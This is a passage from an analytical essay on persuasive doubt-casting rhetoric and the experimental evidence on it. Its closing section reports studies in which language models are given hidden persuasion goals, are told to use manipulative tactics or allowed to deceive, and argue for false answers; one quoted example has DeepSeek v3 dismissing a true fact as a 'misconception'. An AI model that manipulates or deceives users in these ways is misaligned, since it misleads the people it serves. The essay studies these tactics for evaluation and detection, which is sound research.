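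Walton's 2008 paper describes conversational rules that explain why this mistake matters. When one person introduces an assumption, the other can reject it. If they don't, both are treated as accepting it, and anyone who wants to remove it later has to give a good reason. Without rules like these, people would have to prove every premise and could never make progress in a discussion. A loaded question takes advantage of the rules because the listener is busy looking for an answer and lets the assumption pass. In the vaguer letter about the town's water, the writer asked why the council was "so keen for us to stop asking". If the council answers "because we've finished the tests", it has accepted that it wants people to stop asking.

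Insinuation leaves even less to reject. *Skeptics Say, 'Do Your Own Research.' It's Not That Simple* (Ballantyne and Dunning, 2022) quotes a Reddit user who wrote that a friend of a friend had a heart attack two days after a COVID-19 vaccination, and added: "I'm not saying they're connected, but D.Y.O.R." If the user had said that the vaccine caused the heart attack, someone could have asked how many heart attacks would have happened anyway. If two in every thousand adults have a heart attack each year, about 11 in every million will have one in any given two days, vaccinated or not, so many such cases would follow a large vaccination campaign by coincidence. Because the user didn't claim that the vaccine was the cause, they never have to address that figure. But a careful nurse who had noticed a real side effect might use almost the same words, because one case doesn't establish a cause.

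### Doubts that nobody could answer

No evidence can meet a demand for certainty. Suppose researchers follow 3,000 vaccinated children and none of them develops a certain illness. Using a standard approximation called the rule of three, the researchers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 in 3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If they follow 300,000 children and again find no cases, the limit falls to 1 in 100,000. It never reaches zero, so the CDC's phrase "not ruled out" would still apply after any number of studies.

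People who demand certainty couldn't meet that standard for their own beliefs. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen points out that people are limited and have to take shortcuts and trust each other, so nobody can make their beliefs immune to error. But a high standard can be honest. Parents may reasonably want stronger evidence for a drug meant for healthy children than for one meant for dying adults, because a mistake would do more harm. These parents can usually say how much evidence would be enough.

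Raising many doubts can have the same effect as setting an impossible standard. In 1994 the anthropologist Eugenie Scott coined the term "Gish gallop" for the debating style of the creationist Duane Gish, who raised so many points so quickly that his opponents had no time to answer them. Suppose it takes ten seconds to raise a doubt and two minutes to answer it. A debater can raise 60 doubts in ten minutes, and an opponent with the same amount of time can answer five. If each of the 55 unanswered doubts lowers a listener's odds on the accepted view by 5%, someone who was 95% sure of it will end up 53% sure.

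A practiced debater can come up with 60 brief doubts about almost any claim, true or false. If a ten-minute reply leaves 55 of them unanswered, a listener who concludes that the debater is right has misread the evidence. That outcome is about as likely when the claim is true as when it is false (a Bayesian likelihood ratio close to 1), so it is very weak evidence about who is right. Scientists often decline such debates for this reason, although declining can make them look closed-minded.

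Debaters who face a gallop sometimes pick its weakest argument and refute it. This may win over an audience, but it doesn't show whether the strongest argument is sound. It's fairer to ask the other side for its best objection and what it would concede if that objection failed. A long list of objections isn't always a gallop. A referee may raise thirty sound objections to a bad scientific paper, but the authors have weeks or months to reply, and the referee is expected to read the reply.

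### Selective scrutiny

A misleading argument can also consist entirely of valid objections. Suppose ten independent, equally strong studies have tested whether a drug works, and each doubles the odds in favor of the answer it supports. Seven indicate that the drug works and three indicate that it doesn't. If we start from even odds, the three negative studies cancel out three of the positive ones, leaving four doublings, so the odds are 16 to 1 that the drug works.

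A critic then examines the seven favorable studies and finds that five lost track of too many patients to count as evidence. This leaves two studies for the drug and three against, so the odds that it works become 1 to 2. But the critic hasn't checked the three unfavorable studies, and two of them have the same flaw. Removing those as well leaves two studies for the drug and one against, so the odds become 2 to 1.

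| Which studies the critic checks | Studies left for the drug | Studies left against | Odds that it works | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 3 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Only the seven in favor | 2 | 3 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| All ten | 2 | 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |

The critic's discovery should lower confidence in the drug from 94% to 67%, and people who ignore it will remain too confident. But confidence falls further, to 33%, only because the critic stopped after seven studies. Checking the critic's facts wouldn't reveal this, since all five objections are correct. The critic might not know it either, because people tend to look harder for flaws in results they dislike, and they can do so sincerely.

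Even a listener who can't read the three unchecked studies can make a rough correction. If five of the seven studies had the flaw, and the two groups of studies are similar, then about two of the three probably have it too. If the three unfavorable studies had kept track of nearly all their patients, 1 to 2 would be the right answer, and the critic would have been fair despite rejecting studies on only one side.

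### Four tests, and how each can fail

These examples suggest some tests for telling real scrutiny from an imitation. The tests apply to how people argue, so someone could pass them all and still be wrong about the drug or the water.

One test is to check whether the doubter applies *the same standard to both sides*, by asking whether an objection would also count against evidence the doubter accepts. The CDC's revised page on vaccines and autism does badly on this test because it treats observational studies unevenly. The test can wrongly count against an honest critic when the evidence on one side really is worse, as in the last version of the drug example. It can also miss a standard that someone chose for its results. The doubled-odds rule that Philip Morris promoted treated every exposure alike, but it suited the company because its critics were studying secondhand smoke, which raises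 the risk of lung cancer by much less than double.

We can also ask the doubter to *state in advance what would change their mind*. The resident who wanted thirty taps tested did this without being asked. But people can break such a promise or name a condition that will never be met. Some honest people will also struggle to answer. Most of us couldn't name one realistic observation that would convince us the Earth is flat, because we have so many reasons to believe it is round. The test works best if both sides agree beforehand on who will collect the evidence and what each possible result would mean.

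How someone has responded to earlier answers is better evidence than a promise. But it requires a record of the conversation, so it can't help a reader with a single letter or a monitor that checks one message at a time. People also disagree about whether an answer was any good. For decades, cigarette companies had an answer whenever someone asked about cancer, and people were right to keep asking.

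Finally, we can check whether the doubter offers *a positive account that others can attack*. A person who says what they think happened risks being shown wrong, just like the people they criticize. The account has to be specific, though, unlike many of the slogans in the comments that Wood and Douglas studied. This test is unfair to people whose job is to find mistakes, such as an auditor who can show that money is missing without knowing who took it. It can also be hard on people who are right, such as Alfred Wegener, who proposed in 1912 that the continents move. Physicists correctly objected that the forces he suggested were far too weak, and most geologists rejected his theory until the 1960s, when new evidence from the ocean floor showed that the continents do move.

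### Why doubters can seem more trustworthy

Most listeners will go by whether someone seems intelligent and independent, and whether what they say makes sense, rather than apply tests like these. The philosopher Neil Levy explains how seeming intelligent and independent can mislead listeners, and Nguyen explains how seeming to make sense can.

When Russia invaded Ukraine, Levy noticed many people who had never mentioned either country posting their own analyses of the war. In *Intellectual Virtue Signalling* (2023), Levy argues that some of them were showing off their intelligence to gain status. A long, clever thread is better evidence of intelligence than a short slogan because it is hard to write without some. Levy compares this to a gazelle leaping into the air near a predator, which shows that the gazelle is fit because the leap requires fitness.

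This kind of display rewards disagreement. The mainstream view is available from many sources, so people have little reason to follow one more person who repeats it. Someone who rejects it offers something harder to find and looks brave and independent. If Levy is right, skeptical language can spread because it attracts attention, even if nobody intends to deceive.

Levy suggests spotting people who are showing off by looking for someone who comments quickly and at length on many unrelated subjects, without relevant expertise, and usually against the mainstream. He acknowledges that this test will miss many of them and can't give us much confidence about any particular person. He also concedes that these instant experts sometimes have real insights, though he thinks they do more harm than good by drawing attention away from people who know more. He doesn't measure how often they are wrong.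 Wanting attention is also different from imitating scrutiny, since a vain person may still change their mind when they get a good answer.

Nobody has time to investigate everything, so we need some way to decide when to stop. In *The seductions of clarity*, Nguyen suggests that we often go by our feelings, thinking further while we're confused and stopping when things seem clear. But we can feel that we understand something when we don't. A manipulator who can produce that feeling can get us to stop before we notice what's wrong. Manipulators also have an advantage over honest people, because they can make a false account as neat as they like.

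Nguyen adds that the trick works even better if the manipulator makes something else seem confusing, since that draws our attention away. This is one way casting doubt can help a false claim. Questions like "Who picked the laboratory?" and "What happened to the earlier samples?" make the council's account of the water seem murky. "They're covering something up" then explains everything at once and feels like an insight. Some belief systems also prepare their members for criticism. If a radio host predicts that the media will accuse him of lying, his followers may trust him more when it does. Nguyen calls this "evidential pre-emption", a term from the philosopher Endre Begby.

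Nguyen advises us to be suspicious of ideas that seem to explain everything easily. This could lead us to doubt true ideas, which can also be clear and explain a great deal, as the germ theory of disease does. He presents his view of clarity as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. Besides conspiracy theories, his main example is bureaucracies' use of simple scores, such as a university's numerical measures of teaching quality, which can feel more informative than they are. Someone who took his advice would therefore question some official statistics too.

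### Should people do their own research?

If we can't rely on impressions, examining the evidence ourselves usually makes things worse, according to Levy's *Do your own research!* (2022). When experts agree about a technical question, a layperson is more likely to get the right answer by believing them than by investigating. Expertise is very narrow, so even an expert on farming in Renaissance Italy may be unable to judge a claim about intellectual life in its cities. A layperson who reads rival explanations of why the Twin Towers fell will find arguments on both sides that they can't answer. UNC's *Playing the Expert* (2023) calls the result "epistemic cosplay", in which laypeople talk like experts but are repeating the views of whichever experts they happened to choose.

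Levy cites research suggesting that members of conspiracy forums spend a lot of time gathering and assessing evidence, and he doesn't accuse contrarians of laziness. But Chinn found that the more people value doing their own research, the less likely they are to do it. Both may be true, since the most active forum members may be quite unlike the many people who merely approve of the slogan "do your own research."

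Levy does think people should look things up. When we don't know whom to believe, he recommends "shallow research", which means reading reliable sources written for non-experts. Someone who comes across David Irving's Holocaust denial could read a popular book by the historian Richard Evans, but shouldn't search archives in Berlin. Levy also approves of deeper research if the aim is to understand the subject. His example is students whose classroom experiment contradicts Hooke's law, a basic law about springs. They should conclude they made a mistake, but they may still learn from the experiment. Levy thinks laypeople should investigate vaccines and climate change in the same spirit.

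Levy says that people who follow this advice can still change their minds, because enough failures to confirm the official story, of enough different kinds, can begin to count against it. Suppose that an amateur's check fails to confirm the official story 30% of the time when the story is true and 60% of the time when it's false. Each failure then halves the odds that the story is true. Someone who starts out 99% sure should still be 98% sure after one failure, but only 44% sure after seven. However, this calculation assumes that the failures are independent, and the same lack of skill could easily cause all seven. Levy says we should give the official story much more weight than our own findings, but can't say exactly how much more.

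### The case for the doubters

Levy's advice works only if the experts are reliable and we can tell who they are. Some philosophers think this kind of advice too readily dismisses people who distrust official accounts. Lee Basham and M. R. X. Dentith are particularists, who think we should judge each conspiracy theory on its own evidence, whereas generalists think we can be suspicious of conspiracy theories as a class. Particularists point out that powerful people do conspire, as the tobacco companies did, and as President Nixon and his aides did when they covered up their links to the Watergate break-in. Basham also argues that we can't count on journalists and officials to expose every conspiracy, because some truths would be so damaging that they might prefer not to look.

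Generalists can reply that nobody has time to investigate every theory, and that if most theories of a certain kind are false, it's reasonable to start out doubting the next one. But it's hard to know how many are false. Once investigators prove that a conspiracy happened, people tend to call it history instead of a conspiracy theory. Anyone who counts only what people still call conspiracy theories will find a high proportion of false ones, partly because the proven ones are no longer included. Nguyen agrees that we should accept conspiracy theories when there are actual conspiracies. A reasonable compromise is to start with a low probability and be willing to raise it, but this doesn't tell us how low to start or which theories are worth investigating.

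Levy himself gives several reasons to value amateur investigation. Experts who depend on official sources may be afraid to upset them, and an outsider may happen to be in the right place to notice hidden evidence. AIDS activists learned the language of virology so that researchers would listen to them, and made the research more inclusive of people with the disease. Levy thinks that even ill-motivated attacks have probably benefited evolutionary theory and climate science by exposing gaps for scientists to fill. He also accepts that the replication crisis, in which many published findings failed when other researchers repeated the studies, showed that experts in several sciences had been too confident.

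Before the Iraq war, officials used the language of doubt, and their critics turned out to be right. Levy suggests that the apparent expert agreement about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction may have been partly manufactured by promoting some experts and discrediting others. In 2002, the US defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said of the missing proof that "the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". This is wrong as a general rule because, as with the investigation of Bob, finding nothing is evidence of absence if the search was good enough to find something. United Nations inspectors later visited hundreds of sites without finding stockpiles, and American investigators found none after the invasion.

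Cases like those of Copernicus and Wegener show that we shouldn't dismiss doubters automatically. But we remember these two because their ideas were eventually accepted, and we have forgotten most of the people who challenged a consensus and were wrong. We would need to count them too to know how often doubters are right.

Some authorities treated the origin of COVID-19 as settled when it wasn't. In February 2020, a group of scientists published a letter in *The Lancet* that condemned "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". The letter didn't mention that one of its organizers, Peter Daszak, led a group that had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. A year later, Facebook started removing posts claiming that the virus was man-made, but reversed this policy within months.

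Official bodies later came to different conclusions about the origin of COVID-19. In January 2025, the CIA said with low confidence that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one. That June, an advisory group to the World Health Organization found that the available evidence favored a natural spillover from animals. The group said it couldn't rule out a laboratory leak because China had not provided the information it requested.

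People on both sides of the debate over the origin of COVID-19 have argued from ignorance. Some say the virus must have come from a laboratory because nobody has found the infected animal that started the pandemic. Others say it must have come from an animal because nobody has shown that a laboratory had the virus beforehand. Both absences are weak evidence, since investigators never had full access to the early animals or the laboratories' records. People who said in 2020 that a laboratory accident was possible were right, but those who said they knew it had happened didn't have the evidence for that much stronger claim.

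## Does skeptical language persuade people?

Skeptical language can be hard to answer without being persuasive. In the experiment that tested it most directly, a politician who questioned a scientific finding changed readers' beliefs about it no more than one who flatly denied it, and neither had an effect. But the politician who questioned the finding lost much less credibility. In some other experiments, hints did change beliefs, most clearly on a subject few readers had heard of.

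### Questioning a report or denying it

The Dutch have argued for years about how to cut nitrogen pollution, much of which comes from livestock farms and damages nature reserves. Schrijver, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Ways of Casting Doubt*, used this dispute for an experiment in April 2023. They showed 1,606 people, broadly representative of the Dutch population, a made-up article from a popular news site in which a fictional member of parliament responded to a Leiden University report. The report had found that 25 to 30% of nitrogen-sensitive nature reserves were worse affected than expected.

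Each participant read one of three versions, chosen at random. Jansen either called the finding false, cast doubt on it with questions and suggestions, or supported it. Participants then rated the finding, the politician, the university and science in general on seven-point scales.

Neither kind of attack made people doubt the finding or made Jansen look more credible, although Schrijver and colleagues had predicted both effects. Disbelief in the finding was 0.03 points higher after the questions and 0.13 points higher after the flat denial than when Jansen supported the report, and chance could easily explain both differences. Trust in science and the university's credibility hardly changed either. The denial lowered Jansen's credibility by 0.79 points, from about 4. The questions lowered it by 0.14, which was too little to rule out chance.

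The first of those figures has a margin of error of about 0.17 points, so the experiment is good evidence that one article full of questions doesn't change beliefs much, but it could have missed a small effect. Some participants may not have noticed how Jansen phrased the attack. The nitrogen dispute was also widely covered in the news, so many people had probably already made up their minds. And a fictional politician has no loyal supporters, while Schrijver and colleagues point out that false claims from a real politician have changed beliefs in earlier research.

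These are averages, and the effect varied widely between readers. The table shows the change in Jansen's credibility that the regression results imply for different readers, again compared with a Jansen who supported the report.

| Reader | Jansen questions the report | Jansen denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning (2 on an 11-point scale) | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| Right-leaning (8 on the same scale) | +0.64 | +0.35 |
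| Weak populist attitudes (2 out of 7) | −0.79 | −1.74 |
| Strong populist attitudes (6 out of 7) | +1.15 | +1.23 |
| Second-highest of seven education levels | −0.43 | −1.30 |
| Second-lowest education level | +0.54 | +0.44 |

Here "populist" describes people who agree, for example, that politicians should follow the opinions of ordinary people. Right-leaning, populist and less educated readers found Jansen more credible for attacking the report, and the form of the attack made little difference to them. Asking questions helped mainly with other readers, who disliked the attack, but about half as much or less when it was phrased as a question. When the researchers considered all three traits together, education no longer made a clear difference to how people responded to the questions, so its apparent effect probably came from its overlap with politics.

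These readers may have been rating whether they agreed with Jansen. The comparison is with a politician who endorsed the report, whose credibility fell by about a quarter of a point for each step to the right in readers' politics. A farmer who expects nitrogen rules to close the farm has a reason to prefer any politician who attacks the report. But the attack didn't make right-leaning or populist readers more likely than others to disbelieve the finding.

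It is also reasonable to be more lenient toward a question. Someone who questions an accurate report has made a smaller mistake than someone who says it is wrong, so leniency doesn't prove that the wording fooled anyone. To test that, the researchers would have needed additional articles in which the report was faulty and the politician was right to question it. If readers rated the politician the same whether or not the question was justified, they would have been responding only to the form of the attack.

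### What people infer from a question

Psychologists studied accusations phrased as questions long before social media. In 1981, Daniel Wegner and three colleagues published *Incrimination Through Innuendo*, in which people read newspaper headlines about political candidates. Some headlines said a candidate was connected to something disreputable, some asked whether this was true, some denied it, and some were neutral. Readers who saw the question formed a worse impression of the candidate than those who saw a neutral headline. *Denials: A Perilous Art*, a chapter by the rumor researcher Jean-Noël Kapferer, describes findings that innuendo persuaded people less than a direct accusation did, but left a bad impression even when the source had little credibility.

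These readers had only a headline about a stranger to judge by, which is close to the ideal condition for innuendo to work. Voters usually know more than that about a candidate, and the Dutch participants knew more about nitrogen.

Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, proposed that leading questions work because people normally ask things for a reason, so observers assume that the questioner has some evidence. If a reporter asks a mayor when she stopped taking gifts from builders, listeners may suppose that the reporter has evidence she took them. The answer can mislead them further, because people trying to cooperate tend to answer within the terms of the question, as the government did in Walton's example of the "savage" cutbacks.

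If this explanation is right, a question should lose its force when listeners know the questioner would have asked it anyway. David Dodd and Jeffrey Bradshaw tested something similar in 1980. Elizabeth Loftus had already shown in experiments that people who witness an event and then answer a question that assumes a false detail may later remember the detail as real. Dodd and Bradshaw found that this effect vanished when they attributed the questions to a lawyer with an interest in the case. Their experiment concerned memory, whereas most of the research here concerns opinions, but it suggests that people can discount a question if they know who is asking and why.

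Readers may also have become warier of questions in print. The Engaging News Project, a research group at the University of Texas at Austin, found that people felt more negative about question headlines than about traditional ones, and expected less of the stories. It measured what readers thought of the journalism, though, and someone annoyed by "Is your tap water safe?" could still begin to doubt the water.

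### Hints about a conspiracy

In *Not Just Asking Questions*, Lyons, Merola and Reifler (2018) used a little-known conspiracy theory, which claimed that a company had released genetically modified mosquitoes to spread the Zika virus in Brazil so that its parent company could profit from a vaccine. They recruited 1,018 American adults online. One group read only a basic description of the outbreak, and another read the whole theory, attributed to "concerned citizens". A third group read a version that never stated the theory but gave suggestive details, such as that the company had released its mosquitoes before the outbreak and that funding was available for anyone who could solve the crisis. In this version, a Brazilian politician also asked "who benefits?"

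People who read the hint endorsed the theory more than those who read the basic description, by 0.40 standard deviations, or roughly 0.7 points on a seven-point scale. Reading the full theory had nearly twice the effect, at 0.76 standard deviations. Average agreement across the whole sample was just under 3, on the disagreeing side of the scale, so the hint probably left more people unsure than convinced. When asked to explain in their own words why Zika had spread, people who had read the hint were more likely to blame the mosquitoes or a drug company, but they weren't clearly more likely to say that anyone had released the mosquitoes for a sinister purpose.

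Half of the people who read the hint or the theory then read a fact-check, which explained where Zika came from and said that the company had no ties to a vaccine trial. In both groups, the fact-check brought agreement with the theory back to about the level seen with the basic description. Lyons and colleagues had expected it to work less well against the hint, since people who have drawn a conclusion themselves may not notice that a correction contradicts it. A correction would presumably do less if it arrived weeks later or if most readers never saw it.

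The politician's question appeared with the suggestive details, so we can't tell how much the question contributed by itself. An honest reporter might include some of the same details without meaning to imply anything. Lyons and colleagues advise journalists to leave out irrelevant facts that readers could misconstrue during a health crisis, but a fact that seems irrelevant in the first month of an outbreak sometimes turns out to matter.

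A fainter hint on a more familiar subject had no effect in *Explicit voter fraud conspiracy cues increase belief among co-partisans* (Lyons and Workman, 2022). In the two days after the November 2021 elections, 2,111 Americans each read one of five short news articles. One was about cooking. In the other four, an elected official pointed out a fall in "roll-off", which is when people vote in some races on the ballot but skip others. The official said it had dropped from almost 4% of ballots in 2004 to 0.03% in 2020, to the other party's advantage. In two of these articles the official only wondered why, while in the other two the official alleged that the other party had programmed the voting machines to switch votes.

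Only the open allegation changed beliefs, mainly among people who already disliked the accused party. Democrats' average agreement that Republicans had rigged the machines rose from 1.90 to 2.59, about 0.6 standard deviations. The allegation also lowered confidence in elections among supporters of both parties, even though the accused party's supporters generally didn't believe it.

This is a weak test of hints. Lyons and Workman warn that they have no evidence readers understood the official to be hinting at anything, and that the mild version might be better treated as a second control group. Few people have a view on roll-off, and someone who doesn't know the normal figure can't see why 0.03% is odd. Americans had also been hearing about election fraud for a year, much as the Dutch had been hearing about nitrogen. Hints may work only on readers who know enough to understand them but haven't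 yet formed an opinion.

### Small effects on large audiences

A message that persuades few of its readers can still have a large effect if enough people read it. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand applied this idea to vaccine stories on Facebook in a 2024 *Science* paper. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* describes their method. They first measured how 130 vaccine headlines changed survey participants' intention to get vaccinated. They then predicted the effect of 13,206 links that Facebook's roughly 233 million American users could have seen between January and March 2021. According to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*, they used AI to extend the survey results to untested links.

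Headlines with false claims about the vaccine lowered people's intention to get it by 1.5 percentage points. But links that fact-checkers had flagged as false received only 8.7 million views, about one for every 27 users, and the researchers calculated that these links lowered intention by an average of 0.05 points per user. Stories that fact-checkers hadn't flagged, but that implied vaccines were harmful, lowered intention less per view but received hundreds of millions of views. They were estimated to lower intention by 2.28 points per user, 46 times as much as the flagged links.

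One such story, in the *Chicago Tribune*, had a headline that began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine". More than 50 million people saw it, and it had over six times as many views as all the flagged links combined. The headline was true, and the CDC was investigating the death. But like the Reddit user's story about a friend of a friend, it left out how many healthy people die in any two-week period without having been vaccinated.

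MIT Sloan (2024), where Allen and Rand worked, describes stories like this as misleading content from mainstream news sources. But a story can mislead without imitating scrutiny. A newspaper that hid an unexplained death would have deserved criticism, and many of the reporters no doubt wanted to know the cause. The study also grouped stories by whether they made vaccines seem harmful, regardless of their language, so it shows how widely doubt can spread but offers little evidence about phrases like "just asking questions". Its totals are predictions about intentions, based on the assumption that a headline affects someone scrolling through Facebook the same way it affects someone taking a survey.

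### Appeals to independence

People who say "decide for yourself" are appealing to the listener's freedom as well as casting doubt. The best-known research on this kind of appeal concerns requests. In 2000 the psychologists Nicolas Guéguen and Alexandre Pascual had someone ask strangers for bus money. Of those simply asked, 10% gave, compared with 47.5% of those who were also reminded that they were free to accept or refuse. In 2013 Christopher Carpenter combined 42 studies of this "but you are free" technique, with over 22,000 participants, and found that it generally increased compliance, though it worked less well when people didn't have to act straight away.

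The first result is implausibly large for so few words, and much of the early research came from the same small group in France. Critics have since questioned the data in several of Guéguen's papers on other subjects, and a journal retracted one of them in 2019. Even if the technique works as well as Carpenter found, it gets people to do a small favor for someone who has openly asked, which didn't require anyone in these studies to believe anything. The resident who wrote "do your own research, then decide" about the town's water never stated the conclusion readers were supposed to reach, and we can't assume that the same reminder of freedom makes a false claim more convincing.

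Some speakers go further and tell listeners that powerful people don't want them to hear the message. *Alternative science against the corrupt elites?* (Kuru and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment on this tactic with 900 adults in Singapore, most of whom read false claims about COVID-19 vaccines or genetically modified food. Some read the claims in plain language, and others read them in a scientific style, with invented statistics and a table of results. Half of the messages ended with a paragraph claiming that the media and big drug companies were censoring the information.

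The scientific style made the claims slightly more believable, by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The complaint about censorship made them less believable, cancelling most of that gain. On average, no version changed people's intention to get vaccinated. Among people who already thought that scientists serve a corrupt elite, combining the scientific style with the complaint was associated with lower intention to get vaccinated, although Kuru and Zhang regard this finding as provisional. The complaint also used capital letters and exclamation marks, as such messages often do, so readers may have objected to its tone more than to the accusation. A calmer complaint might be more persuasive, as might any complaint in a country where people trust institutions less than Singaporeans do.

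People can also follow "do your own research" as advice. Social media companies and the US Surgeon General have given much the same advice in good faith, telling people to look up stories that seem suspicious. In a paper called *Do Your Own Research*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues tested what happens when people do this. They sent 3,006 Americans popular news articles within 48 hours of publication and encouraged a randomly chosen half of the participants to search online before deciding whether each article was true. Six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles.

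Searching for information about false articles made people more likely to believe them. Participants who were not encouraged to search rated a false or misleading article as true 30% of the time, and those who were encouraged did so 5.5 percentage points more often. On a finer seven-point scale, the increase was too small to rule out chance. In a second experiment, 1,054 people judged a false article before and after searching, and the share who believed it rose by 7.1 percentage points. Of those who had correctly called the article false, 17.6% changed their answer to true. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer to false.

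Searching still raised belief by 6.3 points when Aslett and colleagues gave the same articles to 2,022 new people three to six months after publication, when fact-checks had had more time to appear. It raised belief by 6.7 points in a smaller experiment on stories about COVID-19, which reliable outlets had covered heavily. In these last three experiments, everyone judged the same article twice, and no group did so without searching. Some of the increase may therefore come from seeing a claim again, which tends to make it feel more familiar. The first experiment doesn't have this problem.

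Aslett and colleagues think search results are largely to blame. New or obscure false stories often fall into a "data void", a topic on which search engines find little reliable material. Publishers of such stories can make this worse by using unusual terms that lead searchers to pages with only one point of view. In a fifth experiment, participants installed a browser extension that recorded what their searches returned. The increase in belief was concentrated among people who got low-quality results, and seeing high-quality results was not associated with believing the false story. The increase didn't seem to be limited to people with poor digital skills or to those whose politics the story suited. But participants chose their own search terms, so those who got bad results may have differed in other ways from those who got good ones.

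The preprint analyzes only articles that the fact-checkers judged false or misleading, so it can't show whether searching made people worse at telling true stories from false ones or just more willing to believe whatever they had looked up. In either case, an advocate who coins an unusual phrase and tells people to look it up may be more persuasive than one who provides a link. Levy's advice to read reliable sources written for non-experts would avoid part of this problem, because people who follow it would know where to look.

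### Does doubt change beliefs or protect the speaker?

People may use skeptical language because it changes minds, or mainly because it harms them less than a plain claim would, even when it persuades nobody. The Dutch experiment fits the second explanation, because the two attacks were equally ineffective and only the denial hurt the politician.

In the Zika experiment, the hint both persuaded readers and made the article seem more biased. Readers rated the article's bias on a scale from −3 (against the mosquito company) to 3 (in its favor). Compared with the basic description, the hint moved this rating 0.45 points toward bias against the company, and the full theory moved it 1.12 points. The hint had about half the full theory's effect on belief and 40% of its effect on perceived bias, so it was only slightly more persuasive relative to how biased it made the article seem. A writer who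 wanted to convince as many people as possible with one article would have done better to state the theory, though one with a reputation to lose might still have preferred the hint.

How much skeptical language protects a speaker probably depends on what the audience knows about them. Questions from a lawyer with an obvious interest didn't mislead Dodd and Bradshaw's participants, yet in research that Kapferer describes, innuendo from a source with low credibility still left a bad impression of its target. Both findings can be right, because a lawyer would ask a question that helps their client whether or not there was anything behind it, while even a disreputable newspaper may have heard something. If so, skeptical language is most useful to people whose interest is hidden, and the cigarette companies had good reason to recruit scientists through front organizations.

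Protecting the speaker can also help change beliefs in the long run. A politician who loses 0.14 points of credibility can raise the same doubt again more easily than one who loses 0.79, and a platform that removes only false statements will leave most questions up. Based on the Zika figures, a hint would need slightly less than twice the audience of the full theory to produce the same total change in belief. This assumes that the effects last and add up, which none of these experiments tested. By 1972 the tobacco industry had been raising doubts for nearly twenty years, whereas participants in the Zika, roll-off and nitrogen experiments each read a single article.

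## Do language models arguing for false conclusions use it, and does it help them?

Language models arguing for false answers sometimes cast doubt on the true ones, but nobody has measured whether they cast doubt more often than models arguing for true answers do. The evidence on whether it helps them is mixed. In one experiment, arguments that shifted the burden of proof changed readers' opinions more than factual arguments did. But models told to argue as confident experts, which is nearly the opposite of posing as doubters, have also raised belief in conspiracy theories.

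How often models use a tactic doesn't show how well it works, since a model could raise doubts in every message without changing anyone's mind, or raise them rarely but very effectively.

### How often do models cast doubt?

The closest thing to a count comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). It describes nine experiments on public policy, investments and health supplements, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. About two-thirds of them talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for police use of live facial recognition. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the goal but no tactics, and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. The remaining third read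 cards that favored one side.

The researchers looked for eight tactics in the conversations about public policy, two of which involve doubt. "Doubt in environment" means making people less confident by "raising questions about the validity of information" they get from others, including institutions such as the news media. "Doubt in user's perception" means questioning someone's perspective, abilities or memory, and includes gaslighting. Only doubt about the environment resembles skeptical language as we have used the term, because telling people to "think for yourself" flatters their judgment, while gaslighting undermines it. The other six tactics are appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning an out-group, false promises, false urgency and pressure to conform.

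At least one of the eight tactics appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses when it was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Fear, maligning and guilt were the most common, so these figures mostly reflect tactics other than doubt. A language model counted the tactics, and it was much less reliable on borderline cases.

Honest scrutiny could also meet the definition of doubt about the environment. A model that warns someone about an unreliable newspaper questions the validity of information. Akbulut and colleagues have some evidence that this matters. They generated extra conversations in which another model played the participant. In some of these, Gemini's only job was to help the participant reach a decision. The eight tactics appeared in 1.9% of those helpful responses, compared with 22.3% when Gemini had a goal but no instructions to manipulate. But doubt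 about the environment made up a larger share of the tactics in the helpful conversations.

This matters for detection. Suppose, using invented shares, that doubt made up half of the tactics in the helpful conversations and a tenth of those in the persuasive ones. Doubt would then appear in roughly 1% of helpful responses and 2% of persuasive ones. Finding at least one of the eight tactics would be fairly strong evidence that the model was trying to persuade (a likelihood ratio of about 12), but finding doubt would be much weaker evidence (a ratio of about 2).

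Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, sorted 3,360 arguments by their main deceptive pattern. A quarter of the arguments came from an earlier dataset that Anthropic made with its Claude models, and the rest came from GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models. All the models had been allowed to use deception. People and language models labeled the arguments, but no model labeled arguments from its own family. Experts then merged the resulting 79 candidate tactics into eight.

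One of the eight is "uncertainty exploitation", which means keeping the core of a claim vague and leaving the opponent to disprove it. In Yeo and colleagues' example, a model dismisses objections to a ban on gas cars as "mostly based on speculation", then asks whether we have time to wait for perfect electric cars. So models sometimes shift the burden of proof when they are free to deceive, but Yeo and colleagues don't report how often. In the Claude arguments, the three tactics that most often occurred together were emotional manipulation, slanted framing, and invented or selective evidence. The study also had no honest arguments for comparison, and those might have shifted the burden of proof too.

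Models may also express less doubt about their own claims than people do. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people and models tried to talk quiz takers into right or wrong answers. The people used hedging words such as "maybe" and "probably" about 40% more often than the models.

But a speaker can be certain of a false claim and still sound like a skeptic about the true one. One quiz question was whether Charles Darwin's ship was called the *Beagle*, which it was. DeepSeek v3, assigned to argue that it wasn't, called the correct answer "a common misconception" and later said it was "totally made up over time". The quiz taker replied, "sounds good". DeepSeek spoke as a debunker but offered no evidence, much like the pseudoskeptics Truzzi described. Counting hedging words would not detect this. We can't tell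 from a single chat how common such replies are, and a model arguing for a true answer could fairly call a popular mistake a misconception.

### Testing arguments that shift the burden of proof

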